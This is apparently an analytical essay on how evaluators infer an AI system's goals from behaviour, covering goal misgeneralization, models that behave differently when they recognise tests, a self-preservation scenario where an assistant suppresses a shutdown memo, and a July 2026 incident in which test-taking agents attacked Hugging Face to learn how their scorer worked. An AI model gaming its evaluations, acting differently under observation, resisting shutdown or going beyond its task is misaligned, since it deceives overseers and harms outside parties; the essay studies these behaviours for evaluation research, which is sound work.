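Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on rewards from their algorithm, which compared unlabelled images from the new levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the far end. They trained one agent to maximise the average of the two. For another, a person looked at a picture illustrating each candidate and chose the one for the coin.

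| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin at the far end | 59.13% |
| Trained on the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Trained on the candidate the person chose | 71.70% |

The third agent's training reward is an even mixture, so such mixtures can occur in practice. The table also shows that a score can be weak evidence of an agent's goal. An agent that ignores coins still collects more than half of them because they are often in its way, and the agent trained to seek them misses 28%.

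With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the second agent's 3.6-point lead over random rightward moves. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the lead to skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, rather than to a slight preference for coins. The picture of the agent at the wall is better evidence about which explanation is right than the scores are.

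Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that the agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than simply moving right, and ran further experiments, which suggested it was moving right. They needed to show only that some plausible goal other than the coin explained the behaviour. They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it harder to say that the agent has a single goal.

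In another of their experiments, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and were then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Under the softmax model, the weight on being yellow therefore exceeds the weight on being a line by about 2.1. Weights of 2.1 and 0 fit, but so do 5 and 2.9. It is therefore an invariant conclusion within this model that the agents care more about colour than shape, but not that they are indifferent to shape.

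Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level pursued coins everywhere. Those training levels still fit the goal "get the coin if it's in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end". Training happened to favour the simpler goal of getting the coin wherever it is, which nobody could have known from the training rewards alone.

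### More tests or different tests

When a goal remains uncertain, an evaluator needs to know whether to run the same tests again or design new ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the uncertainty in a way that answers this. Their subject is a person's goal, but the algebra is the same for an AI's. Let $G$ be the goal, and let $Z$ be the behaviour it leads to in every situation that could arise during the observation. Then

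$$H(G\mid\text{record})=H(G\mid Z)+H(Z\mid\text{record}),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits (2 bits for four equally likely possibilities). $H(G\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains because several goals lead to the same behaviour. $H(Z\mid\text{record})$ is the uncertainty that remains because the record doesn't show which behaviour the agent has.

Suppose an evaluator of CoinRun agents starts with four equally likely goals: the coin, the far end, the wall at the far end, and an even mixture of the coin and the far end. All four produce the same behaviour on the training levels, so $H(G\mid Z)$ is 2 bits. Once the coin moves, an agent that wants the far end still behaves like one that wants the wall, but the other two goals each produce a distinct behaviour. This reduces $H(G\mid Z)$ to half a bit.

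Suppose the evaluator records only whether the agent gets the coin, and knows that the rates are 72% for the coin goal, 65% for the mixture and 59% for each of the other two goals. The result of one level then provides less than a hundredth of a bit of information about the goal. A few thousand levels would provide almost all of the 1.5 bits that distinguish the behaviours, but no number of them would provide the remaining half bit, which distinguishes the two goals that share the 59% rate. To get that half bit, the evaluator has to build levels with the wall in a different place.

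Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme case. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, observation can reveal at most 1 bit of information about the goal. An observer who considers all hundred goals equally likely starts with 6.6 bits of uncertainty and still has at least 5.6 bits after observing the behaviour.

In simulations of small random environments with five possible goals, the initial uncertainty was 2.32 bits, and one observation reduced this by 0.50 bits on average. Of the uncertainty that remained, 1.69 bits came from noisy outcomes and only 0.14 from different goals producing the same behaviour, so repeated observation would have removed most of it. I would not expect that balance in tests of language models, where there are many possible goals and many of them lead to the same answer to an ordinary question.

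Uncertainty measured in bits also depends on which goals the evaluator lists. An evaluator who had listed only "coin" and "far end" would end with almost no uncertainty, because an unlisted goal adds nothing to either term.

### When a model can recognise a test

The CoinRun agents had no way to behave differently because somebody was testing them. A language model might, if something in the prompt is typical of tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this case with three assumptions:

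1. The evaluators observe the model in a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on signs that an evaluation is under way.
3. Two of the possible explanations of the model predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction and different behaviour elsewhere.

By the theorem, no test confined to those interactions can distinguish the two explanations. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies. Both explanations give the replies the same probabilities, whatever signs of testing appear, so they give every transcript the same probability and are observationally equivalent. Compliance therefore shows only that the model's policy is one of those that comply when tested, some of which may not comply otherwise.

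The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which amounts to saying that an inseparable pair exists. This is at least possible for real models, since Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to produce a small language model whose compliance depended on signs of evaluation. The dependence needn't be strategic. A model may have come to rely on features that are common in tests, and during the tests it would look the same as one that was hiding something.

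Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. If testing and real use are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information, in bits, that the model's observations carry about whether it is being tested.

For example, if the signs are right 58% of the time, $I$ is about 0.0185 and the limit is 19 percentage points. A model that complied only when the signs indicated a test would comply in 58% of tests and 42% of real interactions, a difference of 16 points. If the signs were right 90% of the time, the limit would exceed 100 points and so rule nothing out. Making tests harder to recognise is therefore worthwhile. But the model's observations include the task itself, so a real situation unlike any test is also a sign that the model is not being tested.

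Passing a test still supports some conclusions. If a model passes all 1,000 tests drawn at random from a collection, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that collection is below 0.3% under the same conditions. This bound holds for every policy in the class, including those that don't share our aims, so passing doesn't show that the model shares them.

### Changing one feature at a time

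Evaluators can often separate two explanations by changing a single feature of a test. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a large study from the UK AI Security Institute, is built on this idea. It discusses a model that resists being shut down. The model may tend to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a scenario that would push it into almost any bad behaviour.

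In one of their test scenarios, an AI assistant decides which messages a chief executive sees, including one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. Suppose the assistant suppresses this message in 10% of episodes, and suppresses an otherwise identical message about changing the printer supplier in 9%. Self-preservation would explain very little of the suppression. If the second figure were 1%, self-preservation would be a much better candidate explanation.

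The same approach works for good behaviour. A model that rarely interferes with its shutdown may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may rarely interfere with anything that people have set up. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to threats that don't look like a shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing cases in which interference could change the outcome with cases in which it couldn't.

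Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features across 11 scenarios and 23 language models, and collected more than 600,000 samples. Six features, such as a threat to replace the AI, were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve some goal. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, were not. The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well, so a high rate of misbehaviour in one scenario is weak evidence of a strategic goal. The researchers call the behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because explanations other than a difference in values often remained.

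They also warn about circular analysis. Misbehaviour was so rare in their first scenarios that they had to adjust the scenarios until it appeared, and they believe this practice is common in the field. Suppose that a model suppresses messages in 2% of episodes, whether or not the messages threaten it. A researcher tries 20 versions of a threatening scenario, with 50 episodes each, and keeps the one with the most suppressions. That version has an 80% chance of showing a rate of at least 6%. When the researcher removes the threat, the rate is likely to fall back towards 2%, so the threat seems to have caused the difference.

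Fresh episodes of the chosen version would remove this error but not a subtler one. A scenario tuned around a threat may stop working when any part of it changes, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

### Recovering a language model's reward

A more ambitious approach is to estimate a reward function for a language model. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) credits an earlier attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), with uncovering inconsistencies in models' preferences, but objects that such work treats the task as estimation and leaves the ambiguity unresolved. Its own method produces a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

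They started with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from a baseline model and one from a version trained to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier had supplied the training reward, so they knew roughly what they ought to find. The method describes each reply $o$ by a list of numbers $\phi(o)$ taken from the language model, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$, and applies softmax choice to each pair:

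$$P(o^+\text{ preferred to }o^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))}}.$$

Here $o^+$ is the trained model's reply, $o^-$ is the baseline's, and $\alpha$ is a fixed noise setting. This setup treats a whole reply as one decision with no later consequences, so potential shaping between steps cannot arise. The pairs show how training changed the model, so a reward inferred from them provides little information about any goal that both versions share.

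The inferred reward ranked the trained model's reply higher in 75% of pairs for a model of about one billion parameters, and in 77% for one with eight billion. On a second task, helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both sizes.

The spread of the posterior was also useful as a warning sign. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, it distinguished the affected replies from normal ones 86–88% of the time, compared with 55–58% for the toxicity score and 50% for chance.

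As a final check, they used the inferred reward to train the baseline model. When they used the reward inferred after the first of five rounds of data, the model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which were harmless but useless. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. This is good evidence that the inferred reward works for prompts of this kind, but many different rewards could pass the same check, just as going to B is consistent with both Reward 1 and Reward 2.

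The case that the ambiguity has shrunk is based largely on the posterior getting narrower. The log-determinant of its covariance matrix, used to measure its width, fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 76.0% to 75.2%.

A posterior can narrow without settling the question, as Ana's and Ben's did. If their weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, then after 10,000 questions the log-determinant of the covariance matrix falls from 0 to about −8.3, but the standard deviation of the accuracy weight falls only from 1 to 0.71.

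The approximation that Bou and colleagues use can make this worse. It treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent two weights that add up to 1 in unknown proportions. For Ana and Ben, the best approximation of this type gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is some thirty times too small and would make it look as if the log had settled their dispute.

Splitting the data into rounds can't add information either. With exact calculation, five updates, each on a different fifth of the data, give the same posterior as one update on all of it. If both runs compared above used the same pairs, the extra narrowness came from the approximate fitting. Repeating the analysis with a different prior would test identification more directly.

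### Separating beliefs from preferences

An agent that walks into a wall may want to be at the wall, or it may believe there is a door there. As with the AI choosing between treatments, an observer can't tell which from the choice alone and needs to measure the agent's beliefs separately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, move around a small grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They knew its true position and the best moves at every step.

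They trained classifiers, called probes, to estimate the model's beliefs about its position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They estimated its values by fitting a softmax choice model to its moves. They then split the expected loss from each move into two parts. The belief–action gap is the loss from not choosing the best move given the estimated belief, and the rest is the loss from not knowing the true state.

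For example, suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in one corridor and a 40% chance that it is in another. Going left is worth 1 in the first corridor and 0 in the second, going right is worth the reverse, and going up is worth 0.3 in either. The agent goes up. An agent that knew the corridor could always get 1, so the expected loss is 0.7. The best move given the belief is left, which is worth 0.6 on average, so the belief–action gap is 0.3. Uncertainty about the corridor accounts for the other 0.4.

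Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to act at once to 0.27 when it could reason in writing first, while the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.31. On this measure, reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the probes read its position less accurately afterwards.

How much this shows depends on how accurate the estimated values are. They predicted only 29.2% of moves in new cases before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the estimated values are wrong, a consistent move can look like a mistake, so some of the apparent improvement may just reflect a better fit. The fit also uses the agent's true position, so it attributes a move based on a mistaken belief to the agent's preferences.

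The second problem seems less serious, because the gap fell by a similar amount, from 0.51 to 0.29, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. In their three clearest cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, when asked, that the way was blocked. If those reports reflect what it believed, a false belief about the wall can't explain those moves.

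### The motive in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This matters for prevention because keeping answers off outside platforms would remove the reason for an attack only if the agents wanted the answers.

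The attack fits both motives, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined at the busiest time. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. At least 86 agents must have had both, so these counts can't separate the motives. The most common of the five other reasons was obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, with 66 cases.

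The classifiers also picked a primary motive for each agent. It was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart, because another agent's transcript might contain a solution or help in understanding the scorer. The two motives would be equally common if the classifiers had wrongly assigned about 15 more agents to the scorer than to solutions or transcripts.

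The agents' beliefs are stronger evidence. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They had also found a way to produce the answers the test expected, but wrongly thought the scorer would check how they got them. An agent with those beliefs has little use for an answer key and good reason to find out about the scorer. The attack also grew out of joint projects to fool the scorer.

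METR's analysis has several weaknesses. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its actions. Finally, METR couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so it couldn't test whether agents would still attack if given full details of the scorer.

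It is harder to tell how much the agents cared about one another. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. But many of these agents thought they had already failed, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose an agent values passing its own test at 1 and helping the others at $v$, and estimates its chance of passing at $p$. If it gives up that chance to help them, this shows only that $v$ is greater than $p$. When $p$ is 1%, almost any positive $v$ fits, so the agents with the highest $p$ are the most informative. Even their behaviour could be explained another way, because other agents had asked for these experiments, sometimes insistently, and a researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

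A report on such an incident could fairly claim the following:

The investigators distinguished seven motives for joining the attack: learning about the scorer, finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, exploring opportunistically, following an assignment from another agent, resetting the software their task was about, and helping other agents. Most of the sampled agents expressed interest in both the scorer and solutions. According to an automated classification that the investigators did not check in detail, learning about the scorer was more often the primary motive, and the agents' stated beliefs support this. Whichever motive was primary, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The evidence does not establish how much they valued other agents' success or how they would behave in a test whose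 scoring they understood, and nobody has rerun the main model under changed conditions.

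## Judging tests of goal-directedness

An evaluator who can't tell which goal a system has may still want to know whether it has one. Some of the behaviour people fear from AI agents, such as acquiring resources or resisting interference, could serve many goals. Several research groups have therefore tried to measure *goal-directedness*.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much attributing goals helps with that prediction.

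In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To test the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese, we assign it a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

1. List every average utility the mouse could achieve, from −1 if it always misses the cheese to 1 if it always gets it.
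2. For each average, find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. These turn out to be softmax policies, each with its own consistency coefficient $\beta$, which can be negative.
3. Pick the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves. Here it goes to the cheese 80% of the time and has $\beta=\log 2$.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual moves: $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2=-0.50$.
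5. Subtract the same figure for a coin toss, $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$. The score is 0.19.

For a Markov decision process with $k$ actions at each step, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_{\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac1k\Big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the observed policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax policy for the utility function $U$. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each decision adds evidence.

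If the utility function is unknown, we choose a class of candidates, compute the score for each, and keep the highest score. The class might contain every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Adding a constant or changing the scale doesn't affect the score, so only three candidates matter: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or doesn't care. Their scores are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.

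### One score for every goal that fits

The first two candidates tie because the measure doesn't depend on the sign of the utility function. Reversing the sign of $U$ has the same effect as reversing the sign of $\beta$, and the search covers both signs of $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy minimising a utility function can score as highly as one maximising it. They suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

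This correction helps when we have a particular utility function in mind, but not with the sign-flipped agent. The mouse would score 0.19 for wanting the cheese and −0.19 for wanting to avoid it, and keeping the highest score would always select the reading in which the system succeeds. This convention is sensible, but the behaviour doesn't support it over the alternative.

The same kind of tie can extend along a continuous family. Ana's and Ben's goals, and every other goal with $a+b=1$, predict exactly that the system will send the correct draft 73.1% of the time. Each of them scores 0.11. When a goal predicts a single repeated decision exactly, its score is

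$$\log k-H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the observed choices. The goal doesn't appear in this expression, and no goal can score higher, because no forecast of a distribution beats the distribution itself. The highest score is therefore an invariant conclusion, which Ana and Ben can report together without settling their dispute.

Even when no candidate goal fits exactly, the highest score depends only on the policy, the environment and the class of candidates. So one can show that some goal in the class predicts a system's behaviour well without knowing which goal the system has.

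Attributing a goal to a system can predict its behaviour well even if the system has no preferences. For example, a system without preferences that was built to send the correct draft 73.1% of the time would also score 0.11. This is not a problem on Dennett's view, since attributing a goal to that system would be just as useful. Someone who uses "goal" to mean a state inside the system that causes its behaviour needs further evidence.

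### The class of goals

The score can change completely depending on which outcomes the utility function is allowed to use. The table gives the highest score for several mice under three classes of utility functions.

| Mouse | Depends on getting the cheese | Depends on the side it ends up on | Depends on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goes to the cheese 80% of the time** | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| **Always goes to the cheese** | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
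| **Always avoids the cheese** | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| **Always goes left** | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **Tosses a coin** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A clockwork mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so no preference about cheese predicts its moves better than a coin toss, but a preference for going left predicts them perfectly. With the third class of goals, each mouse's moves exactly fit some goal, so the score only measures how predictable the mouse is.

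The same thing happens whenever the utility function may depend freely on the system's own actions, because the allowed utility functions then include the trivial reward made of log-probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it wouldn't be very insightful to score a language model with respect to the text it outputs. They recommend using only utility functions that don't depend on the system's actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

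Leaving actions out of the rewards can lower the score of a system that cares about them. The two-state system scores 0.14 per decision over a long run when rewards can depend on both state and action, but at most 0.12 when they depend on state alone. If the evaluator leaves out the outcome a system cares about most, the score may be close to zero.

A high score also doesn't show that the best-scoring goal is the right one. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to a strip, and at each size scored a policy optimal for the actual reward. The score for that reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the task got easier. When they searched over utility functions represented by a neural network, the highest score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always headed for the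 nearest part of the goal, so a reward for reaching only that part predicted its path better than the actual reward did.

The gap was wider when the policy made mistakes. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best alternative the search found. The search can also miss the best candidate. With a single goal square, its results averaged 34.3, while the actual reward scored 37.8, even though such a network should be able to represent that reward closely. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the result of such a search as a lower bound.

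The score also doesn't separate the goals a system pursues for their own sake from those it pursues as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the earlier outcome scores at least as high as the later one. An agent that collects passwords to copy a file could therefore score at least as high for collecting the passwords as for copying the file.

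### Strength of motive and consistency of choice

It is tempting to interpret a high score as a strong desire, but behaviour of this kind doesn't reveal how strong a desire is. For two options whose rewards differ by $g$, softmax choice with temperature $\tau$ gives

$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

If a system's preference for one of two options has strength 2 and its temperature, which sets how noisy its choices are, is also 2, it picks the preferred option with probability 0.73. A system with half the preference strength and half the temperature picks it with the same probability.

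The ambiguity persists when decisions have later consequences. If we multiply every reward and the temperature by $k$, the values $V=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q/\tau}$ and $Q$ are also multiplied by $k$, so the ratio $Q/\tau$ and the policy stay the same. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show the same for two-player competitive games, and contrast this multiplicative ambiguity with the additive one from potential shaping. The multiplicative ambiguity disappears if we know the temperature; otherwise, the two-state system's plane of rewards becomes a three-dimensional family.

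The usual solution is to fix the scale. Virk and colleagues set the overall size of the reward weights to 1. If the true size is 5 and the true temperature is 2, this gives a temperature of 0.4, but the relative weights are still correct. We can therefore still learn whether a system cares more about accuracy than brevity, but not how much it cares, because the normalisation has fixed that quantity. In *Choice with multiple alternatives*, a teaching note on economists' choice models, Bierlaire warns that a scale parameter still exists when we can't identify it, and that this matters when we apply the model.

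For example, suppose we fine the system 1 point for choosing its preferred option. If the gap was 2, it falls to 1, and at temperature 2 the system still chooses that option 62% of the time. If the gap was 1, it falls to 0, and the system chooses that option 50% of the time. We could then infer the temperature from how often the system chooses the option, but only if we knew that the fine was worth 1 point to the system.

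Comparisons between systems are especially easy to get wrong. If model X sends the accurate draft 88% of the time and model Y 73%, a standard analysis with the temperature set to 1 gives X a weight of 2 on accuracy and Y a weight of 1. X may care more about accuracy, or it may just choose more consistently. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* warns marketers about the same mistake when they compare groups of customers. Even specialists often make this mistake. Hess and Train (2017) say that numerous published papers wrongly claim to have estimated how consistency varies between people, although the models can't separate this variation from other differences.

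Measuring a second motive can help show whether consistency alone could explain the difference between X and Y. Suppose X also picks the shorter of two equally accurate drafts 88% of the time, and Y does so 73% of the time. Both models then give accuracy and brevity equal weight, so X's greater consistency could explain the whole difference. If X instead picks the shorter draft only 73% of the time, it gives accuracy twice as much weight as brevity while Y still gives them equal weight, and a difference in consistency alone can't explain that.

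The same question arises in psychiatric research. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (2013), Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues reanalysed 392 sessions in which people judged briefly shown pictures and sometimes won money for correct answers. They concluded that depression reduced people's sensitivity to reward more than it affected how fast they learned. Their softmax rule has no separate temperature, so noisier choices would also lower the estimated sensitivity. But the model also includes a weight for following the task's instructions, and general noise would lower that weight and the reward sensitivity in the same proportion. A fall in reward sensitivity alone would therefore be better evidence of a change in motivation than a fall in both.

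Calculating MEG involves trying every $\beta$ instead of choosing a scale, so $U$ and $2U$ get the same score. MEG therefore can't distinguish an intense but erratic desire from a mild but steady one. The Functional Intentionality Test, proposed by Chiappetta and Mahari in 2026 and described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has a similar problem. It rates, among other things, whether a system keeps to its goal when someone tries to redirect it, and its levels are meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk. A system might resist redirection because it gives its original goal a large weight or because it gives the new request a small one. The rating can usefully describe behaviour in either case, but it doesn't measure strength of purpose.

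### Allowing for ability

A system may also do badly because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

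$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of ability}-\text{random performance}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. Everitt and colleagues estimated the model's ability by separately asking it to find the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

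With three blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 16.25 cm. If a model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.2 cm but its towers average 15.9 cm, it scores $(15.9-15)/(16.2-15)=0.9/1.2=0.75$.

Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without being told the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Transcript length didn't explain the drop.

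The goal-directedness score differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their scores. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the method will stay interesting for longer than the ranking.

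The method relies on models trying hard in the ability tests. If the model in the example had been equally careless there, its estimated ceiling might have been 15.9 cm, and it would have scored 1. The method can't distinguish low effort on every task from low ability with full effort, or from any of the continuous range of combinations in between. The score compares effort in the large task with effort in the small ones. Everitt and colleagues assume that the small tasks require less goal-directedness, and they say that a full score on one task doesn't establish full goal-directedness in general. A score well below 1 is therefore more informative than a score of 1, provided the model understood how to combine the subtasks.

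A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Measuring an 8 cm block once gives a standard error of 0.8 cm, and averaging four measurements reduces it to 0.4 cm. A model that stops after one measurement may care little about the tower, or it may care a lot about finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained it to finish quickly.

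### Comparing actions with beliefs

A capable system can try hard and still fail because it has misunderstood its situation. To check for this, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They used gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also studied, and gave it a complete text map of a grid with walls and a goal square.

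The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its average performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed the grids or swapped the start and the goal. They take this as evidence that the model responded to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But if the original grids were as likely to face one way as another, comparing averages could miss a directional bias. An agent that did well only when the goal was on its right would improve on about as many reflected grids as it got worse on, so its average would barely change. Counting changes on individual grids, whether up or down, would be a stricter test.

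When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The detours are errors if reaching the goal square is the only goal we consider, but they are evidence of a second goal if we also allow a preference for keys.

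The probes estimated what the model represented in each cell of the grid. The best kind of probe identified about 70–75% of cells correctly. It blurred the positions of the agent and the goal, but its best guesses were on average less than two cells away. Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would have been optimal if this decoded map were accurate. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. They interpret these moves as failures of belief rather than of goal-directedness.

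That figure needs a baseline, because on an open grid a decoded map with the goal in a random place would make about half of all moves look right. The results for grids with few walls, 88% and 82%, are well above that, so the explanation is plausible for those grids. In the most maze-like grids, the result was 37%. Overall, the model's moves fitted the decoded map slightly worse than the real grid, 82.5% against 86.9%. The fit improved when the researchers considered several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this enlarges the class of possible beliefs and so makes it easier for any move to count as right, just as a larger class of goals can inflate MEG.

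After the model reasoned in writing, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's next-move accuracy rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Plans of five or more moves were also easier to decode before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues think the model's focus shifts from the layout to its immediate action. When they altered its activations, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so the probes may decode information the model doesn't use, which is a general problem with internal evidence.

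### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern cases that the definition of MEG already handles.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every mouse scores 0 for cheese, because all policies earn the same utility and the only policy in step 2 is the random one. Rajcic and Søgaard say instead that moving at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so any agent counts as directed towards anything beyond its influence. They point out that 0 is also the maximum in this case, so all behaviours tie, but a tie at 0 means only that the test gives no evidence. They are less sure about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, but it also scores 0, as long as the utility function depends only on where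 the mouse ends up. These examples do involve a real continuous ambiguity, since any weight on cheese fits a mouse that can never get any, and putting cheese in the grid is the remedy.

Their objection about granularity concerns a continuous family of goals. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. As with the coin and the far end in CoinRun, any mixture of these goals fits the behaviour until somebody separates them, for instance by swapping the cheese for another food. Goals that predict the same moves receive the same score, so the objection counts against naming the mouse's goal but not against saying that it has one. The same is true of their mouse that has learned to look for something yellow and so finds cheese, where yellow objects that aren't cheese would separate the goals.

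Only one of the examples is purely about naming. An astronaut flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus, whether or not she knows it. Both descriptions refer to the same destination and imply the same route, so we can choose the name by convention.

Other objections concern neither kind of ambiguity. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each may base its decision on what the other will do, and Rajcic and Søgaard show that modelling this quickly becomes intractable. This is a serious problem for working out the best strategy for both mice, but less so for scoring one mouse against the other's observed behaviour. That score may not hold, however, if the other mouse changes its strategy.

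They also point out that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. This doesn't affect MEG, which uses only behaviour, but it makes goals harder to find inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

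The conclusion is stronger than the result supports. In a linear network with one hidden unit, weights of 2 and 3 compute the same function as weights of 6 and 1, because only their product matters. This differs from the usual problem, in which a family of goals fits one behaviour, because here a continuous family of weights fits one task. A probe that fails on the raw weights might succeed on their product. One could also give each network examples from both tasks and see which it classifies correctly.

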